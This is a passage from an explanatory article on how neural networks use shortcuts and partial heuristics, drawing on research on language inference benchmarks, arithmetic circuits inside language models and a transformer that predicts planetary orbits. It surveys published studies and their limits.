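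In the same experiment, the researchers left two patterns out of the added data, both with a clause at the start of the premise. One used words such as "unless", which leave open whether the clause is true, and the other used words such as "because", which imply that it is. BERT scored 100% on the "unless" pattern and 3% on the "because" pattern. It had gone from accepting these clauses too readily to rejecting nearly all of them. When the only passive sentences in the added data were ones whose hypothesis did not follow, BERT also scored 0% on passive sentences whose hypothesis did. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

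The improvement carried over to a separate dataset that used different words and a construction absent from HANS. Its sentences made comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. BERT improved greatly on short sentences and modestly on long ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest this is because most sentences in HANS are short.

Someone has to know the heuristic before they can write counterexamples of this kind. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method that searches for shortcuts automatically and then trains the network to rely on them less. On the HANS pairs where the shared-word rule fails, an ordinary BERT got 9.5% right. With the new method it got 54.3%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.6% to 83.7%. The two HANS scores vary a lot, by about 10 and 19 points either way, and 54.3% is still close to guessing.

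### Larger language models on the same test

BERT has about 110 million weights. Later language models have billions, and people usually give them written instructions instead of fine-tuning them on a dataset such as MNLI. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of these models on 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic. The table shows how accurate six of them were on pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer, when they received instructions but no solved examples.

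| Model | Shared words | Contiguous subsequence | Complete phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion weights | 40.0% | 46.4% | 25.4% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 had overcome the shared-word rule, on which BERT had failed almost completely. It also accepted about 96% of the hypotheses that did follow from their premises, so it was not rejecting everything. It still made many errors on the other two heuristics, where the hypothesis consists of consecutive words copied from the premise.

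Larger models were not always more accurate. Yuan and colleagues also put three solved MNLI pairs in the prompt before each question. The smallest LLaMA 2 model then correctly judged 75.3% of the pairs whose shared words wrongly suggest entailment, the middle one 48.5% and the largest 3.6%. The largest model answered "entailment" for nearly every HANS pair.

The overlap between the sentences seems to have contributed to that result, because the model scored 57.8% on a balanced set of ordinary MNLI pairs, where always answering "entailment" would score 33%. ChatGLM3-6B, a smaller model, also accepted every HANS pair when given examples, but it scored only 35.6% on the ordinary pairs and was probably repeating one answer.

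Constant answers are a problem in other inference tests too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests 29 models on inferences involving words about probability. The best model was right 81.8% of the time. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, scored 54.8% by nearly always answering "yes". It was right 99.7% and 87.8% of the time on the two types of question where "yes" was correct, but 16.0% and 3.0% of the time on the two where "no" was correct.

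Asking the models to reason in writing before answering helped overall but unevenly. GPT-4's score rose from 80.0% to 94.0% on misleading complete phrases but fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on misleading subsequences. In one example, Gemini Pro had to decide whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails that the professor recommended them. It answered "entailment" after writing that the sentences were "syntactically identical", which only restated the heuristic.

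These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones are much more capable. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) still lists high word overlap among the cues that make language models more likely to predict "entailment". The closest evidence for models in use in 2026 comes from tests of other cues.

### Negations, familiar statements and common verbs

Yuan and colleagues also added a true but irrelevant statement containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the end of ordinary MNLI hypotheses. This does not change whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Negation words are common in MNLI's contradictions, so a model could use them as a cue for that label. However, a careful reader might also answer "neutral" because the premise does not mention colours, so the fall may not be due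 entirely to reliance on negation.

Only a model with a lot of stored knowledge can use familiarity as a cue. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that the hypothesis almost never followed. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't entail that he is a politician from Texas. They also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they had labeled the hypothesis true.

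The researchers then used the original premises to compare pairs where familiarity gives the right answer with pairs where it misleads. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but a model can get this right without using the premise because the conclusion is a familiar fact. "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", since a company can own something it never bought, yet this conclusion is just as familiar. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when familiarity helped and 10.8 when it misled.

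Changing the names gave further evidence that the models were using stored facts. Whether "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice" depends only on the verb phrase, so it shouldn't matter if another name and another food replace India and rice. With the original names, GPT-3.5 accepted 92.3% of the hypotheses that followed. With random common names it accepted 55.3%, and with random rare names 66.5%. (People's beliefs also affect their logical judgements, as a later section describes.)

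Another cue is how common the verbs are. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that when a hypothesis follows from its premise, its verb tends to be more common than the premise's. This is because a specific statement entails a more general one, as "she whispered to him" entails "she talked to him", and general verbs are usually more common. In WordNet, a database of word meanings, the general verbs in such pairs were about three times as frequent as the specific ones.

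Judging by frequency is therefore a useful heuristic, but it fails when a common verb entails a rarer one or a rare verb does not entail a more common one. Cheng and colleagues split a set of inference pairs by whether frequency gave the right answer. LLaMA-3-70B scored 84.3 out of 100 on the pairs where it did and 70.6 on the rest. The smaller LLaMA-3-8B scored 74.0 and 61.7. Fine-tuning the smaller model on another inference dataset raised its first score by 11 points, to 85.2, but its second by less than one point, to 62.5, so most of the apparent progress in inference came from cases the heuristic could handle.

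A model that does well on the shared-word part of HANS, as GPT-4 does, may still use shortcuts elsewhere. But the results do not establish that errors moved from shared words to these other cues as models improved, because nobody ran all the tests on the same series of models, and BERT may have used some of the other cues too.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on sentences with all the nouns removed. The seven models that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI. On ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models, the same seven models kept only 14% to 29%.

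MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorized its answers. To test this, the researchers built new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, including its cues, and others avoided the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which deleted words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept more of their accuracy on the others. The models could not have seen the new pairs, so the advantage on the MNLI-style pairs must have come from the cues and not from memory.

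All eight models were right 93% to 98% of the time on intact sentences written to avoid the cues, so the earlier result does not show that they need the cues. A model may rely on "not" when the nouns are missing and still use the meaning of a complete sentence. However, there were only 168 new pairs with cues and 148 without, the pairs were fairly easy, and usually only one volunteer had checked each label. The study also did not determine how much the models still use word overlap.

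### Sentence patterns as a sign of subject matter

The HANS heuristics concern the relation between two sentences. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the grammatical pattern of a single prompt can also become a cue. They labeled each word with its part of speech and called a frequent sequence of labels a syntactic template. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most questions with this template are about geography, a model could learn to give a geographical answer to any prompt with the same template. In their main example, a model answered "France" to the nonsense prompt "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has this template.

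They call a template spuriously predictive of a domain, or subject area, when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole. Bayes' rule shows why this makes it a cue:

P(domain given template) ÷ P(domain) = P(template given domain) ÷ P(template)

Suppose geography makes up 5% of the examples, and a template appears in 60% of the geography examples but only 4% of all examples. The template is 15 times as common in geography examples as it is overall, so an example that contains it has a 75% chance of being about geography, up from 5%.

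Shaib and colleagues made this link perfect in a training set of 21,606 examples by giving each domain one template of its own. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as the pair Paris and France, and sorted them into domains by type of relation, such as a place's country or a work's genre. They then fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2, a family of open language models, to complete sentences about these pairs.

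They tested the models with five wordings of each prompt, four that keep the template and a paraphrase that changes it. They also used templates from other domains, for example by putting a city and its country into the template for genres. The table shows how often OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights gave the expected answer.

| Wording | Example, with "France" as the expected answer | Own domain's template | Another domain's template |
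|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.13 | 0.24 |
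| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | 0.84 | 0.50 |

(The examples show only the country domain's own wording. In the last column, the prompts use the corresponding wordings from other domains.)

When prompts with the exact wording used a template from another domain, the model's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.40. Accuracy also fell in smaller versions of the model, from 0.93 to 0.42 with one billion weights and from 0.92 to 0.51 with seven billion. Within the domain, the model did as well on prompts with antonyms as on prompts with synonyms, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that syntax can override meaning.

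The antonym result is weaker than it sounds. "Lack a superficial detachment" is a double negative that could easily mean having a connection. Other antonym prompts reverse the meaning more clearly, for example by saying that one thing "rarely connects to" another, but they still have no correct answer for the model to give instead of "France".

The results on the nonsense sentences also suggest that the model used more than the sequence of parts of speech. These sentences have the same sequence as the exact wording, so a model that used only this sequence should have done just as well on them, but the tested model scored 0.13. The antonym example keeps small words such as "is", "a" and "with", which the nonsense example mostly replaces, so the model may have responded to a mixture of grammar and familiar wording.

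### An artificial link and ordinary training data

One objection is that the researchers created the link they then found. They also wrote the templates to be neutral, so that no word would reveal the domain. For example, "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" could end in "the Seine" as easily as "France". In this training set, the template was the main clue to which relation the prompt was about, so learning to use it was correct.

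Some of the errors fit this reading. In training, one domain's template always called for the kind of thing something is. When a model received Catalonia in that template, it answered "province", which the researchers marked wrong because they expected "Spain". The experiment shows that fine-tuning can make a model treat a sentence pattern as an instruction. It gives little evidence about what a model does when the pattern conflicts with clear words, because the prompts contained few of them.

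Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested models on FlanV2, a real collection of instruction data in which each task comes with a fixed set of templates. If a model answered an example correctly with a template's original wording, they counted that template as in-domain for the example, and otherwise as cross-domain. This meant they didn't need to know which template went with which example in training. They then reworded the templates and compared the two groups.

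One task was to label the mood of Twitter messages as positive, negative or neutral. With synonyms, OLMo 2 with seven billion weights scored 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain, GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both. On sentence-inference questions, OLMo 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.46 and GPT-4o from 0.44 to 0.21, while Llama 4 Maverick barely changed (0.84 and 0.81).

The sorting method probably produces part of this gap. A model sensitive to wording for any reason will tend to do better on slight variations of prompts it got right than on variations of prompts it got wrong. OLMo 2 also did not show the full pattern the researchers consider typical of a template shortcut, which includes high in-domain scores on antonyms and nonsense. On the Twitter messages, it scored 0.46 on antonyms and 0.15 on nonsense. Under the paper's classification, these scores look more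 like evidence of a link between particular words and a domain.

Some individual answers suggest that models ignored the meaning of the prompt. Asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful message, GPT-4o-mini answered that the attitude was positive. But it isn't clear whether the template caused this or the model just overlooked the "not".

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on these tasks. They recommend training data with more varied sentence patterns within each subject, which would supply counterexamples much as the added pairs did for MNLI. They did not test this remedy or study models that reason before answering.

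## Arithmetic inside language models: many partial rules instead of one procedure

Most of the evidence so far comes from changing a network's input and watching its answer. For arithmetic, researchers have also looked inside language models to see how they reach answers. A model that completes "226 − 68 =" with 158 might have learned a general procedure for subtraction or memorised the answer.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favour some answers over others. This falls between memorising answers and following a general algorithm. No single rule is enough to solve a problem, but together the rules usually make the right answer the most probable one.

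### Finding the parts that matter

The researchers studied four open models: Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, Pythia with 6.9 billion and GPT-J with 6 billion. Each problem had two whole numbers up to 300 and one of the four basic operations. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and these models treat each number of this size as a single token. The model therefore produces its whole answer in one step, without writing out intermediate work, by computing a score for every possible token and turning the scores into probabilities.

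To locate the parts of the model that do the arithmetic, the researchers swapped internal activations, the numbers that a part of the network produces while it processes a text. They ran the model on "21 + 17 =" and stored the activations. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", replaced the activation of one part with the stored one, and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. With P for a probability before the swap and P* for the same probability after it, the measure is:

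effect = ½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) ÷ P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) ÷ P*(158)]

Suppose a swap raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers the probability of 158 from 90% to 30%. Both terms equal 2, so the effect is 2. Swapping a part that plays no role in the calculation gives an effect near 0.

Only a few of the model's attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, had a large effect. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads took part in all four operations, each copying a different part of the problem (the first number, the operation sign or the second number) to the end.

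The calculation itself happens mostly in the second half of the network, in units called neurons. Each neuron responds to a particular pattern in the model's current state. When active, it adds its own fixed list of numbers to that state, which can raise the scores of some answers and lower those of others. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the swaps for single neurons and ranked the neurons by effect. They then kept only the top neurons in each layer of the second half and replaced the activations of the rest with averages over many problems. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep the right answer's score at or near the top. The important neurons differed between operations, so the researchers analysed each operation separately.

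### The kinds of rule

The researchers plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Many plots showed regular stripes, bands or grids, which suggested five types of rule.

| Type of rule | Example of a neuron |
|---|---|
| Range | Responds to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | Responds to subtractions with an answer divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | Responds to additions with a 6 in the tens place of the answer |
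| Equal numbers | Responds when a number is subtracted from itself, and favours 0 |
| Several results (division only) | Favours a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7 |

Some neurons respond to one of the two numbers in the problem instead of the answer. These neurons often pass information to neurons in later layers rather than directly favouring any sensible answer.

A program then compared each neuron with each rule. For a rule that applied to 1,000 problems, for example, the program took the 1,000 problems on which the neuron was most active, or on which it contributed most to the right answer, and counted a match if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. By this standard, 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

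The 60% threshold is strict for narrow rules but loose for broad ones. Half of all whole numbers are even, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still overlap with the rule "the first number is even" by about 50%. The researchers also chose the types of rule after looking at the plots. The 91% therefore shows that most of the neurons have a recognisable pattern, but not that each one follows its rule closely.

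### Subtracting 68 from 226

A made-up example shows how such neurons can together determine one answer. Suppose three rules apply to 226 − 68: the answer lies between 150 and 180, it ends in 8, and it leaves remainder 2 on division by 3. The researchers found a neuron for the first rule, and the other two illustrate types of rules they found. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules. Their remainders on division by 3 are 2, 0 and 1, so only 158 fits all three.

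The network does not strike out candidates one after another, as a person might. Its neurons add to the scores, and the highest total wins. If each rule adds one point, the scores look like this:

| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 160 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

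Without the remainder rule, 158 would tie with 168 and 178. The real network uses far more neurons, and they contribute unequal amounts, so losing one rule does less damage.

### Switching rules off

To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type of rule at a time, such as those for an even first number, a technique called ablation. They then tested the model on problems it had previously solved. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and usually by less on other problems.

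The researchers give two reasons why accuracy did not fall further. Other rules still support the right answer, and some neurons do not respond to every problem their rule covers. When the researchers switched off neurons from several rules that applied to a single problem, the model usually failed on that problem. Switching off the same number of neurons from other rules did much less harm. Knowing only the two numbers and the answer, the researchers could therefore predict which neurons the model needed for a problem, which is strong evidence that the rules describe something real.

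### Why wrong answers are wrong

The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications right. In a comparison of 50 problems it got right and 50 it got wrong, the ones it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so the errors can't be explained by too few rules applying to those problems.

When the researchers added up how much all the matching neurons contributed to the right answer's score, the total was lower for the problems the model got wrong. A neuron may match a problem but fail to respond to it, or it may respond but add very little to that score.

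But the difference was slight and the sample was small. The researchers also measured only the support for the right answer, while an error depends on how much support a wrong answer receives. A rule such as "the answer is even" supports 156 and 160 as much as 158, so the right answer may not stand out even when many rules match it.

### How the rules develop in training

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different points in its training, so the researchers could follow the rules over time. They checked every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest copy they examined that was good at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually. At each point, neurons that kept their rule until the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the rule neurons' total contribution. Switching off the 25 best-matching neurons per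 layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy.

Small networks trained only on arithmetic can behave very differently. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a network that at first only memorised its examples of modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. Much later, its accuracy on new problems rose suddenly because it had developed a compact general method. Pythia showed no such switch, although one could have happened before step 23,000.

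### Two paths in Claude

Anthropic found fewer and broader parts when it traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). One path estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. Queloz and Beckmann give the estimate as about 92 and the last digit as 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

When the work is split this way, the estimate can be off by up to four and still lead to the right answer. An estimate of 89 would be off by six and would point to 85, so such a method would tend to make errors of exactly ten. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites research that found a related pattern, that models tend to get a single digit wrong, and traced it to separate groups of neurons for each decimal place.

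When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Claude had apparently learned to explain addition from human-written text and had learned separately how to add. Anthropic cautions that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so Claude may have other paths for addition.

### Numbers on circles

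Neither account fully explains how a neuron can detect the last digit of an answer that the model has not yet given. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer an explanation based on how models store numbers. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers below 100.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that a model stores a number as a position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, along with a value that grows steadily with the number. Together these form a generalised helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. On a circle with period T, the number a is stored as cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), the coordinates of a point that has moved a steps around a dial with T marks.

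Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which gives the method its name, the Clock algorithm. On the dial with ten marks, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Moving 9 steps forward from 6 passes the top and ends at 5, the last digit of the sum. On the dial with 100 marks, the same addition ends at 95.

The large dial alone would be enough in principle, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 96. The dial with two marks separates odd numbers from even ones, so 95 and 96 are on opposite sides of it.

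To test the account, the researchers replaced GPT-J's internal state for the first number with a reconstruction from the helix alone. The reconstruction had about 86% of the real state's effect on the right answer's score, compared with about 74% for a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size. But for multiplication by 1.5, the helix had about 66% of the effect and the general summary about 85%, so the model probably stores numbers in other ways too.

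Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two positions into one. They suspect the model uses a trigonometric identity such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but did not find it in the network. They also say the Clock method could be one of several that a model uses at once.

### Fitting the accounts together

The rule "the answer leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5" and the position "2 on the dial with five marks" express the same fact about a number, so the accounts may describe the same neurons in different words. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence for this, in the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

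The researchers identified 28 neurons in a single layer that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. The neurons form groups, and each group tracks the sum on a dial with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 marks. Switching off all 28 lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons of this kind in the layer lowered it only to 86%, and most of the new errors came when both numbers were large. They suspect they missed some neurons for the larger dials.

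The model uses the same neurons for problems about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. To confirm this, the researchers copied part of the model's state from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14. For many month questions that the model got wrong, the copied state still produced the correct sum, so the error came from converting the sum to a month.

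*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) instead reports separate groups of neurons that produce the hundreds, tens and units digits in parallel, and interprets this as evidence of structured processes rather than mere heuristics. Carrying is difficult for any such scheme, because the tens digit of 36 + 59 depends on the units. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that a model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it imprecisely.

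The question was still open in October 2026, when *Close enough?*, a study of multiplication errors, listed the digit-by-digit account alongside several versions of the trigonometric one without choosing between them. It also cited evidence that models from different families share wave-like representations of numbers, which makes it less likely that the circles are specific to one model.

### The same neurons for symbols, code and words

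Models often solve a problem in one form and fail on the same problem in another. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights got 75.4% of 2,520 multiplications right when they were written in symbols, 96.9% when written as Python code and 65.3% when written as word problems. This could mean the model has a separate set of rules for each form.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights mostly use the same neurons for arithmetic problems in different forms. They ranked the neurons separately for each of three forms. Switching off the neurons that ranked high in all three quickly ruined the models' arithmetic, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

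They then took problems that the model solved as code or as word problems but not in symbols. While the model ran the symbolic version, they replaced the shared neurons' activations with those from the successful run. This repaired more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% for multiplication. For division, activations from word problems repaired about 90% of the failures, but the share repaired by activations from code varied more. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost nothing.

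The copied activations came from a run that had already reached the right answer to the same problem, so they may have carried that answer. The repairs show that the later layers use these neurons in much the same way whatever form the problem takes, but not what went wrong earlier in the failed run. In word problems, for instance, the model may have failed to pick out the right numbers or operation.

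The shared neurons often had different roles in different forms. Naganna and colleagues sorted them into families of rules, such as those based on the answer's range or remainder. On average, only 30.6% of the neurons belonged to exactly the same families in all three forms, though most had at least some families in common. For example, a neuron that tracks ranges when a problem is written in symbols may also respond to digit patterns when it is written in code.

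### When partial rules amount to an algorithm

Calling partial rules heuristics may seem arbitrary if together they cover every case, since some well-defined methods of calculation consist entirely of partial rules. For example, any one of the remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 leaves dozens of candidates among the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, but the three together identify exactly one, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. A machine can add two numbers by adding each pair of remainders separately, without handling the numbers themselves. So a model may still have an algorithm even though each neuron's rule is ambiguous.

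Queloz and Beckmann use the term "coalitional computation" for cases like Claude's addition, where each path narrows down the answer but only the combination determines it. They suggest judging such a system by whether its internal states mirror the structure of the task and would give correct answers across a stated range of cases. Under this test, reliability is a matter of degree, and a system made of many parts can count as sound.

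The model's errors also do not show whether it uses many partial rules or one procedure. Nikankin and colleagues contrast its imperfect accuracy with the robustness of a genuine algorithm, but a network can also carry out a sound method imprecisely. They found that the right number had weak support when the model answered wrongly, but we would expect the same from a noisy Clock method.

A better distinction is whether anything ensures that the rules are complete. In the remainder system, the three divisors always single out one number, and each rule applies whenever it should. In Llama 3, a neuron that usually responds when the first number is even may miss some even numbers. Training corrects such misses only as far as doing so lowers the loss, and large numbers are probably rarer in the training text than small ones.

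GPT-J's addition scores fit the idea that it uses many partial rules. It got 80.5% of sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, where both numbers were below 100, but 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, where the numbers went up to 300. The prompts also differed, so the size of the numbers may not explain the whole gap. Still, a person who knows how to carry would lose much less accuracy when the numbers had a third digit.

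Ablation is another way to test whether the rules are independent or parts of one method. Removing an independent rule should harm mainly the problems it covers, while removing part of a single method should damage most answers in a similar way. Nikankin and colleagues removed one type of rule at a time and found that this harmed mainly the problems that type covered. Feucht and colleagues found a pattern closer to that of a single method. When they switched off just the two neurons that separate odd sums from even ones, the model's probabilities shifted towards neighbouring answers.

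For addition, the evidence now favours an organised but imperfect method whose parts look like separate rules when examined one by one. The case for a looser collection is stronger for multiplication and division, where the helix fits less well and different neurons matter. In both cases the whole is still a heuristic, because nothing guarantees the right answer. (Researchers have also described a model of the board game Othello as a bag of heuristics, as the next section explains.)

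The rules for 226 − 68 concern the numbers themselves, and each one is true of the right answer. The model makes mistakes because the rules are incomplete or too weak, not because they rely on something irrelevant, as an image classifier does when it uses the grass behind a cow to recognize the cow.

### What written working and tools change

All these results concern answers that a model gives in one step. The models studied, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2021 to 2024, and current models are far more capable. The open models have between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Most of the studies used models that store each number as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues point out that a model that reads each digit separately might use a different method, because the procedures people learn at school depend on separating the digits.

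A model that answers in one step can perform only as many operations in sequence as its layers allow. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, identifies this depth as the main limit on what models can work out without writing intermediate steps. The survey also describes models that learned to solve chains of calculations without written steps by using a shortcut. They treated every operation as if the order of the numbers did not matter, as in addition. These models did well when the statements in a problem came in a fixed order, but their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the statements.

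Writing out the steps removes part of this limit, because the model can read its earlier results in the text and reuse them. To subtract 68 from 226, it can write 226 − 60 = 166 and then 166 − 8 = 158. According to Pan and colleagues, written steps help most in mathematics and symbolic logic, and much less on questions that mainly require knowledge.

The model still computes each small step internally, though, so it still uses the partial rules, but on easier problems. Errors also accumulate over many steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step calculation is entirely right only about 82% of the time, unless the model corrects its mistakes.

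A model that uses a calculator or runs a short program doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. It still has to choose the operation and enter the right numbers, and it can use heuristics for that too. A later section describes word problems in which irrelevant numbers cause models to make mistakes.

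## Predicting planetary orbits without the law of gravity

A language model can add well using a collection of partial rules, so right answers alone do not show whether a network has learned the process behind them. Astronomers could likewise predict the orbits of planets before they could explain them. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers falling objects and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits very accurately has also learned something like Newton's law.

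A world model is a network's internal account of the process that generates its data. Vafa and colleagues define one in terms of state, the facts that determine what happens next. For a planet and its star, the state consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. Two histories that end in the same state have the same future, so a network with the right world model should treat them alike.

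### Training on simulated solar systems

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The simulation followed Newton's laws but left out the planets' tiny pull on one another. They recorded positions at intervals of either a week or six months, producing a sequence of 1,000 observations for each system.

The researchers turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU). One AU is the Earth's distance from the sun. A 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learned to predict the next position from all the earlier ones.

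The model's predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (R² above 0.9999). Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet had not moved when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

Many internal methods could produce forecasts this good. To narrow them down, Vafa and colleagues use what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how the network generalises from a few examples of a new task. They invent a small task whose answers depend only on the state, fine-tune a copy of the network on it, and record the copy's answers to new inputs. Repeating this with many tasks shows which inputs the network tends to treat alike.

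In one of their simpler test cases, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can move left, move right or stay. For each task, a separate coin flip labels each position 0 or 1. The moves "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. A network that tracks the position will give the same answer for both routes to position 2 in every task. Its answers for positions 2 and 3 will differ in about half the tasks, because two coin flips disagree half the time.

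A network that went by the last move would get this wrong in both directions. It would give "stay, right" and "right, right" the same answer although they end in different places, and it would separate "stay, right" from "right, right, left" although they end in the same place. The probe has a measure for each kind of mistake:

respecting state = how often inputs with the same state get the same answer

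distinguishing state = how often inputs with different states get different answers

Vafa and colleagues average the two measures over many tasks and pairs of inputs, then rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Neither measure is enough alone, since a network that always gives the same answer respects state perfectly but can't distinguish one state from another.

A transformer trained on the walker's moves always predicted a legal next move, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing state. An LSTM, an older design that reads one item at a time and updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

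Orbital states vary continuously and two are almost never identical, so the test for orbits has to measure degrees of similarity. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the orbit network on 100 tasks and measured how closely the answers to different inputs agreed. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The network often gave different answers for orbits in nearly the same state and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

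### Asking for the force

Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict this force for the planets of our solar system, giving it the true value at 1% of the points. It predicted the force poorly at the other points. An oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar states did well, so 1% of the forces is enough for a learner that uses the right state.

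The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and looked for the law its predictions implied. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The program could combine addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions and called each sample a galaxy.

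| Sample | Formula fitted to the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

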